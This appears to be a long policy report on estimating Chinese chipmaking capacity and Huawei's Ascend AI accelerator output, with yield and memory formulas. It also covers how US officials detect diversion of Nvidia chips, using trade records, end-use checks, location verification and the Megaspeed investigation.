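Suppose a factory has 30 immersion machines, each handling 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, for a total of 3.6 million passes a month. If every wafer needs 40 passes, the factory can process 90,000 wafers a month. If finer patterns require 60 passes, it can process 60,000. The analyst repeats the calculation for etching, deposition and measuring machines. The smallest result is the limit for the whole factory, since every wafer has to go through every type of machine.

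Analysts who count only a factory's lithography machines can badly overestimate its output. In December 2024 industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at two Shanghai factories. SMIC had said it would split production about evenly between them, so the newer factory, SN2, should have been able to process about 42,500 wafers a month, but it was making only about 20,000 at 7 nm. SMIC had stocked up on Dutch lithography machines before the Netherlands restricted them, but it was short of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. The shortage of inspection machines also lowered the yield, because it made defects harder to find and fix.

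Analysts can start such an inventory with import records. China's customs service publishes monthly figures by type of machine and country of origin, and analysts can divide value by quantity to get an average price, which helps them guess whether the machines were old or advanced models. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) cites a congressional committee's figure of about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. Import records provide earlier evidence than teardowns, because a machine crosses the border months before it contributes to a finished chip, and analysts can't take the chip apart until it is on sale.

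Equipment makers' quarterly accounts are a useful check on customs data. China accounted for roughly 16 per cent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But companies rarely name the buyer of each machine, and they rely mainly on the customer to tell them where it goes, at least until an engineer visits to service it.

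Buyers may lie about what they will make with the equipment. CSIS's sources said that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American equipment legally by telling the sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. They never used some of it, and in a sale completed in early 2025 they passed machines on to SMIC's SN2 factory, which also received equipment from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. An inventory based on customs and sales records would have placed the machines in the right country but the wrong factories, and would have missed the rise in SMIC's capacity. SMIC now expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, on government orders, so analysts will have to count machines there too.

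CSIS's sources said that once SN2 had the equipment, the size of the building became the next limit. Analysts can use satellite pictures to measure a new hall, watch builders add power lines and cooling systems, and see roughly when construction ends, often within days of the picture being taken. Thermal images can show whether the factory is giving off heat, but heat is only a rough guide to output, because a factory has to keep its clean rooms filtered and cooled even when many of the machines are idle. Neither kind of picture shows which machines are inside or what their yield is.

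There are few good public examples. Taylor Ogan, an investor based in Shenzhen, said that Google Earth had once shown nothing at the site of a Huawei lithography laboratory there and now showed a building. The images confirm that something was built, but Ogan's account of what thousands of people were doing inside must have come from another source.

### Documents and people

Patents and research papers show which problems engineers are working on. At the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, a team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). But an inventor can get a patent without building a production machine, and patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing. Papers can appear sooner,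 but engineers on a secret project may not publish at all.

Job advertisements are more current, because employers post them when they are short of staff. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with doctorates. Its scientists had just helped to get China's EUV prototype running, but the prototype's optics were still weak. Tenders can be more specific. Chinese factories have put some equipment purchases out to public bidding, and the notices may give the type of machine, the number wanted and the winning supplier. The notices appear before delivery, but they don't cover private purchases, which are likely to include whatever the factory most wants to hide.

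Only insiders can supply some of the most important numbers, such as yield. They can also supply them quickly, but outsiders can seldom check what they say. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported that the yield on SMIC's AI chips had risen to about 40 per cent. CSIS's sources insisted that it was still 20 per cent. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that worked but fell short of full performance, in which case both groups could have been honest.

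Former employees know a factory or a supplier in detail, but their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. Current employees take greater risks by talking, and employers can limit what each of them knows. Reuters learned that recruits to the EUV project worked under false names and that Huawei kept its teams apart. Intelligence agencies face the same barriers when they recruit someone inside, though they can compare that person's account with intercepted messages. A secret source may report a breakthrough months before any public evidence exists, or may repeat a manager's exaggerated claim.

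### Judging a machine that has made nothing

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built an EUV lithography machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Its main sources were two people who knew the project. Former ASML engineers had finished the machine early that year by copying the company's design. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

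Analysts have no chip to take apart, so they have to judge the machine by its parts. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the light source would need to be powerful, reliable and clean enough. An EUV source fires a laser at drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the debris can dirty the mirrors that focus the light. Those mirrors were the prototype's main weakness, because the team could not get optics like those that Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML. The team had also salvaged parts from older ASML machines, which helps in building one prototype but is little evidence of whether Chinese suppliers could make the parts for a hundred.

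The light-sensitive coating on a wafer needs a fixed dose of energy, so a light source with half the power takes twice as long to expose it. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 per cent of the source's parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML needed about 250 watts to make its machines fast enough for volume production. All else being equal, exposures with the Chinese source would take nearly 17 times as long.

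In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China might hope the company's announcement would persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Another Korean professor said that state-funded projects were under pressure to show results. Experts Jo consulted doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported in August that the Shenzhen prototype had still produced no chips.

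Low and colleagues use ASML's history as a rough timetable and put large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped early machines in 2006, and commercial chips made with its technology appeared in 2019. The insiders' target of 2030 is for working chips from a prototype, so it doesn't contradict this forecast. One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and China has advantages that ASML lacked, including former ASML engineers and the knowledge that the technology works. I would still give the timetable more weight than the official target, because ASML spent most of the years between its first machines and 2019 making them reliable enough for a factory.

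China is much closer with immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company with no website, had begun making them in series. The Information, an American technology publication, had reported plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reporters learned from corporate and recruitment records that Aishengna has seven billion yuan of registered capital and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up that had been testing a prototype in 2025.

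Reports differ on whether the machines have been delivered. Reuters wrote on 29 July that delivery was planned for later in the year, and its source expected more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that chipmakers were trying them out. Either way, five machines is far fewer than the 130 that James gives as ASML's annual figure, or the average of 45 a year that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

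Past promises are a reason for caution about the new machines. In 2023 CSIS reported that another Shanghai company, SMEE, expected to have a 28 nm machine on the market by the end of that year. Ahn remembers the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine and has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. JPMorgan's analysts wrote that a factory would want to know the new machines' yield, speed, accuracy in aligning one layer with the next, and reliability over thousands of wafers. Low and colleagues expect Chinese immersion machines to enter large-scale use for 7 nm chips only in the mid-2030s.

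A teardown might not settle the question when that happens. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their chip slices whether SMIC had doubled its lines once or twice, but not which kind of light had printed them. Identifying the maker of the machine would be even harder. Repeat orders from SMIC would be better evidence, especially if SMIC could still buy from ASML.

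## Estimating how many AI chips a country produces

Once analysts have estimated how many wafers a factory can process, they can calculate how many AI accelerators it could make. The calculation is simple, but companies keep some of the necessary figures secret, and a memory shortage can hold output far below the factory's capacity. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000.

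### From wafers to finished chips

The basic formula is:

*chips = wafers started × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield*

Only the wafers the factory uses for accelerators count toward the estimate, not those it uses for phone chips. Packaging yield is the share of chips that work after a packaging company joins the dies to their memory.

The number of dies on a wafer depends on the wafer's diameter, *d*, and the area of one die, *A*:

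*dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

In this formula, πd² ÷ 4A is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the rest subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. By area alone, 106 of these dies would fit on a 300 mm wafer. Subtracting about 26 for the incomplete dies at the edge leaves 80.

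The simplest estimate of die yield is the Poisson formula, which assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. With *A* now in square centimetres and *D* as the average number of defects per square centimetre:

*die yield = e^(−A × D)*

At 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 6.65 cm² has 0.665 defects on average, and about 51 per cent of dies have none.

The example below uses a hypothetical factory that starts 1,000 accelerator wafers a month for a year. It assumes that each chip contains two dies and that 75 per cent of packaged chips work.

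| Step | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers started | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Dies, at 80 per wafer | 960,000 | 960,000 |
| Die yield | 51.4% | 26.4% |
| Working dies | 494,000 | 254,000 |
| Chips assembled, with two dies each | 247,000 | 127,000 |
| Working chips | 185,000 | 95,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a separate limit:

*chips ≤ HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield*

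Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the packaging company would use nearly 2 million stacks to assemble 247,000 chips, including the stacks lost in chips that failed. If it could get only 1 million stacks, it could assemble 125,000 chips, of which about 94,000 would work, no matter how many good dies it had.

### The inputs that matter most

An analyst who overestimates the number of wafers by 10 per cent will overestimate the number of chips by 10 per cent. For a 665 mm² die, a similar percentage error in defect density has a smaller effect when the density is below about 0.15 defects per cm² and a larger effect when it is above that. Doubling the density from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves the output in the example, and doubling it again reduces output to about 25,000 chips.

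Defects reduce yield more for large dies than for small ones. Epoch AI calculates that a factory with a 70 per cent yield on a 137 mm² phone die would have a 12 per cent yield on an 800 mm² die at the same defect density. The yield for a 910C die would be about 18 per cent. SMIC could therefore have a good yield on phone chips and still discard most of its accelerator dies.

Huawei has probably redesigned its chips with this in mind. Its Ascend 950, new in 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At 0.2 defects per cm², the two formulas give about 64 working dies of that size per wafer, compared with 21 of the 910C's dies. Huawei could get three times as many chips from the same wafers without any improvement at SMIC, and an analyst still using the old die size would miss the increase.

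Yield is also the hardest input to observe. CSIS's and the Financial Times' sources disagreed over whether it was 20 or 40 per cent, and Mizuho Securities estimated about 30 per cent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If these are die yields, the wafers in the example would produce 72,000, 144,000 and 108,000 chips respectively. But some of them may be yields for finished chips. If the 40 per cent figure already included packaging losses, the same wafers would produce 192,000 chips. The Poisson formula can't show which yield is right, because real defects tend to cluster and leave more dies untouched than it predicts, and because a company can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

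Outsiders also know little about how SMIC divides its wafers between products. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. They thought SMIC gave accelerators a fairly small share because phone chips made better business sense, but that it could quickly change this. Analysts can at least set limits on the share, although they have no comparable check on yield. Accelerators can't use more wafers than SMIC can process, and Huawei's phone sales give some idea of how many go into phone chips.

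The formula can be used to check other people's claims. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. But at 80 dies per wafer, that many wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies even if every die worked.

### The memory limit

By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the supply of HBM was limiting Huawei's production more than the supply of dies. They calculated that Huawei had access to enough dies for 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025 but expected it to make only 805,000. For 2026, they forecast more than 5 million chips if memory were unlimited, and 250,000 to 300,000 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. The assumption about memory therefore changes the estimate far more than any of the disagreements about yield would.

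Until then Huawei had relied on foreign memory. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in those few weeks and that China acquired 13 million in all, which would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip.

Analysts can estimate what remains of such a stockpile by subtracting what Huawei has used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Allowing for packaging losses, the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei made 100,000 fewer 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, it had enough memory left to make 100,000 more in 2026.

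The amount of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to estimate. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and assumed that anything above the usual level came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. It called the result highly speculative.

Forecasts of Chinese-made HBM also depend on when new capacity becomes available. SemiAnalysis expected ChangXin Memory Technologies to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that ChangXin reaches 30,000 only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of how many Ascends Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

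### Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (Combs, *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported this upper limit as the number Huawei would be able to make. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave a figure of 200,000, which TrendForce described as covering advanced chips for AI training or smartphones. His figure can't have included smartphone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of smartphones.

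Forecasts from outside the government were higher. According to Tsai and Li of DIGITIMES, the Financial Times reported in February that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. In May TechNode cited a Mizuho forecast of 700,000 chips. TrendForce cited a Wall Street Journal report of more than 800,000.

The investment bank Jefferies, often counted among the higher forecasters, gave no number of chips in the report that Combs described in June. The report put SMIC's capacity at nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month and said only that Huawei could reach "serious numbers" of 910Cs if yields improved. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* contains almost the same sentences, so the two reports are probably not independent.

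In September Patel and colleagues dismissed the 200,000 figure as "significantly off the mark". The same month, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei expected up to 1 million dies in 2025. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

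| Source | What the figure covers | Number for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Times, February | Planned 910B and 910C chips | 400,000 |
| Mizuho, May | Ascend chips shipped | 700,000 |
| Kessler, June | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 or fewer |
| Patel and colleagues, September | Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg, September | Dies, including stock | Up to 1 million |
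| IDC, after the year ended | Huawei accelerators shipped | About 812,000 |

IDC's count supports the forecasts of around 800,000. Huawei's revenue provides a rough check. The Financial Times put its 2025 revenue from AI chips at $7.5 billion, according to Arámburo of Reuters. That works out at about $9,200 a chip if Huawei sold 812,000 chips, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The higher figure is close to Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip.

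Kessler's figure was therefore much too low as a forecast of Huawei's Ascend shipments. It may have been closer as an estimate of what SMIC would supply, because Huawei also had a stockpile of dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that the stockpile held more than 2.9 million dies. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which would have contained roughly 2 million dies. They say SMIC made some of these, but the stockpile was large enough to supply them all, even if Huawei lost a fifth of it in packaging. IDC's number is thus very weak evidence of SMIC's output. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher quoted by The Wire China, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC at all if it could make that many chips itself.

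Even SMIC alone could have made more than 200,000 910Cs without new machines. With a die yield of 20 per cent and the example's packaging losses, 200,000 would take about 2,800 wafers a month, a small part of what SMIC could process, though SMIC might well have chosen to use no more than that.

Some of the other gaps arise because some figures are for dies and others are for finished chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so the roughly 300,000 that Bloomberg's sources expected in 2025 would use 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have about 700,000 chips, not a million. The Wire China similarly refers to a stockpile of 2 to 3 million "AI chips" from TSMC, but Patel and colleagues count these as dies, which would make only half as many 910Cs.

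Estimates can also agree on the total number of chips but differ widely on computing power. Patel and colleagues estimated that 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number. If Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in all, their mix would contain about a third more dies than Bloomberg's, and so have roughly a third more computing power.

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, according to IDC, and Huawei accounted for about half of them. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head followed with 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 each. Cambricon fell short of the 142,000 that Goldman Sachs had expected and was aiming for half a million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. IDC counts chips by the company that sells them, so its total for Chinese companies can include dies and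 memory made abroad.

### The estimates for 2026

In late 2025, when the White House was considering allowing H200 sales to China, its officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted the figure in a letter to Lutnick. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* contrasted that estimate with reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000.

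SMIC could plausibly have made the dies for 3 million 910Cs. At the example's defect densities, they would take 16,000 to 32,000 wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 a month in 2026. But the chips would also need at least 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice what China had stockpiled. The White House figure makes most sense as an estimate of how many dies SMIC could make, regardless of memory supply.

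Bloomberg reported that Huawei itself planned for 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those in stock. Those would make only 700,000 chips, of which 600,000 would be 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 would be a new model with four.

Epoch AI later estimated a total of about 1.5 million chips, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of how many Huawei expected to ship. Half are 950PRs, a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The rest are 950DTs, which have faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 240,000 of these with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

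Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's input. Prefill takes a lot of calculation but moves less data in and out of memory than writing the answer does. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to Patel and colleagues' estimate of 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also includes the 950PR and chips with foreign HBM.

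The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are among the less certain parts of the estimate. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips, half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

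The shortage may continue into 2027. In early December Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). If customers do, analysts will have to look for HBM among many buyers instead of one.

There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the evidence so far favours Epoch AI's estimate over the White House's. Memory is scarce and prices are rising, which would be surprising if Huawei were making several million 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for that model is 430,000.

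Epoch AI also converts its estimates into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many calculations each chip can do per second. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about half, so Huawei's computing output is growing more slowly than its number of chips. The 1.5 million Ascends are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar ratio for 2025, about 5 per cent, assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips. It called that assumption "very aggressive", but IDC's count was slightly higher.

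## Detecting and counting chips that get past the controls

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user or country that the rules do not allow. Nvidia makes so many chips that diverting 4 per cent of its 2026 output to China would provide about as much compute as all the Ascend chips Huawei makes that year. Diversion is hard to spot because the chip is genuine, the first sale often looks legal and the paperwork names a plausible buyer.

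Smuggling an accelerator into China breaks American law, but renting one abroad was generally lawful until November 2026.

### Trade, payment and sales records

A company that ships advanced chips from the United States must declare the product, value, destination and recipient. BIS can search these declarations for odd patterns, such as a newly founded company buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. In May 2025 BIS also gave sellers a list of warning signs, including a data centre whose owner cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.5 kilowatts, so 10,000 need about 15 megawatts. A buyer of that many chips with only a 3-megawatt connection either has another site or does not plan to run all the chips itself.

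American export declarations miss much of the trade, because manufacturers assemble many Nvidia servers in Asia and ship them straight to customers there. Investigators and journalists fill part of the gap with other countries' customs records, which companies compile into databases and sell. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records showing that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Import records like these are good evidence that a server arrived in a country, but they don't show whether it stayed there.

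Payments can reveal a buyer that the shipping papers leave out. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and since 2022 the Treasury and BIS have told them the usual signs of export evasion. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over Nvidia chips sent to China, and cited nearly $4 million in transfers from China. But banks see names and amounts, not what was shipped, and many payments between two Asian companies don't pass through an American bank.

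Sellers know more than banks, but each usually knows only its own customer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which may sell to a distributor that then sells to a data centre. To trace one chip, investigators have to match serial numbers across all these companies. Billing addresses can mislead them. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore because customers there handled the invoices, but less than 2 per cent came from goods shipped to Singapore.

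### Visiting the buyer

During an end-use check, an officer can inspect a sample of the goods. If a seller's records list 1,000 servers at a data centre but 50 are missing, an officer who picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines has about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one missing server. With 60 serial numbers, the chance is about 95 per cent. A short visit can be quite informative, provided that the officer has the seller's list beforehand and the data centre's staff do not choose the sample.

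BIS has few people to make these visits. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers check every kind of controlled good, including aircraft parts and chemicals.

Officers also need the host government's consent. In China the commerce ministry arranges the visits, so officers can't turn up unannounced. In October 2022 BIS tried to discourage delays. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List.

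An inspection that finds every chip in place shows only where the chips were that day. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg and fits on a pallet, so its owner can move it the following week. Inspectors can also be deceived during the visit. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro over servers that allegedly went to China through a Southeast Asian company. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to find. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

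### Informants, trackers and prosecutions

People in the chip trade, such as employees, rival resellers and freight agents, can tell investigators which of thousands of ordinary-looking orders to examine. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. Rewards would probably bring in more tips, including bad ones about competitors, so BIS would need staff to sort through them.

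Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. Some trackers were on the boxes and others were hidden in the packaging or the servers. A tracker can show a route that no document records, which makes it useful evidence in court. But officials can only track shipments they already suspect, and these are not a random sample, so the results can't be scaled up to the whole trade.

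Court cases provide the most reliable public evidence, since prosecutors have to name the goods, dates and defendants. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

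Other governments prosecute under their own laws. Singapore punishes people who lie to suppliers, although it does not enforce American export controls as such. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server companies about where the equipment would go. Prosecutors there can win such a case without proving that a chip reached China.

### Chips that report their location

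Officials would need fewer visits if a chip could prove roughly where it was. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed a way to do this with the time that a message takes to travel. Each chip would hold a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known place would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with the key and send it back. The server would check the signature and measure the delay. Because nothing travels faster than light:

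*distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that responds to a server within 2 milliseconds can be no more than 300 km from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A chip in the nearby Malaysian state of Johor could respond in one or two. Real delays are longer because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum.

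A busy network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, so congestion may cause false alarms without hiding distant chips. The method's main technical weakness is that anyone who copied a chip's key could respond from a different place. A missing response is also hard to interpret, since the chip may be in China, broken or unplugged. Officials would still learn which owners to visit first, which is very useful to an agency with so few officers.

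The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported advanced chips. Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls in its hardware, arguing that they would create security weaknesses and damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust has some basis, since China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over claims, which Nvidia denied, that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shutdown functions. By December, according to Reuters, Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Such software helps honest owners find stolen servers, but it is unlikely to expose smuggling because smugglers have no reason to install it.

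Even a perfect location-verification system would not identify who was using a chip. If a developer in Beijing trained a model remotely on a chip in Johor, the system would correctly show that the chip was in Johor.

### The Megaspeed case

American officials used several of these methods on Megaspeed, but it is still not publicly known where its chips went. On 16 November 2026, after a week of press reports, the Commerce and Justice departments published a short chronology. They said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and had opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

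In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice departments did not say what the agents had found.

There may have been an earlier request for records. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that American authorities had asked for material on Megaspeed in late 2024, but he did not name the authority. He also described a post-shipment review of whether the hardware had reached the customer and destination on the sales paperwork.

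The New York Times reported a much less orderly handover. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), which reproduces part of the article, reports that Commerce's work came to a "sudden halt" in late 2025. Teter had emailed the investigators to ask about the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke procedure and might taint the case. People familiar with the matter said the government moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it.

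*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler responded by telling the agents to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

YAC News describes a separate restriction, first reported by Yahoo Finance. Some weeks after Teter telephoned Kessler, Commerce investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction. A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", and Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. The timing does not show that the call caused the instruction, or that the instruction changed the investigation.

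Cooperation with Singapore seems to have been poor after the joint visit. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* cites a Washington Post report that Singapore asked American authorities for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". Singaporean police were looking into suspected false declarations over server purchases. They found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for playing down her role in Megaspeed. They are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

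The same Reuters article covers reports that American officials suspected her of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Even if true, they would not be evidence that any chip crossed a border.

Nvidia's "no sell" decision did not stop Megaspeed's purchases. Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut it off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A manufacturer can refuse to sell to a customer, but servers may already be with distributors or on order through another firm. An Entity List entry has more force because it binds every seller of goods that American rules cover.

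BIS took that step on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and will normally refuse licences to supply them. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not need to prove smuggling, and officials can act on such a risk long before they could convict anyone, so the burden of proof alone does not easily explain the 17 months. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors have announced no charges.

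### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Even the suspected offence is unclear. The Times described an investigation into smuggling chips into China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology policy, describes Megaspeed as under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and only rented them out, that could have been legal at the time.

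It would also depend on who owned Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the data centre was. BIS's listing gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies, and 7Road is also the name of a Chinese video-game company.

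Before BIS closed it, remote access was a larger gap in the rules than any that smugglers exploited. Chinese developers that rented chips got technical support and a reliable supply without having to pay a smuggler. Rhodium Group treats smuggling and unregulated remote access as separate back doors, and argues that American policy would be coherent only if officials closed both.

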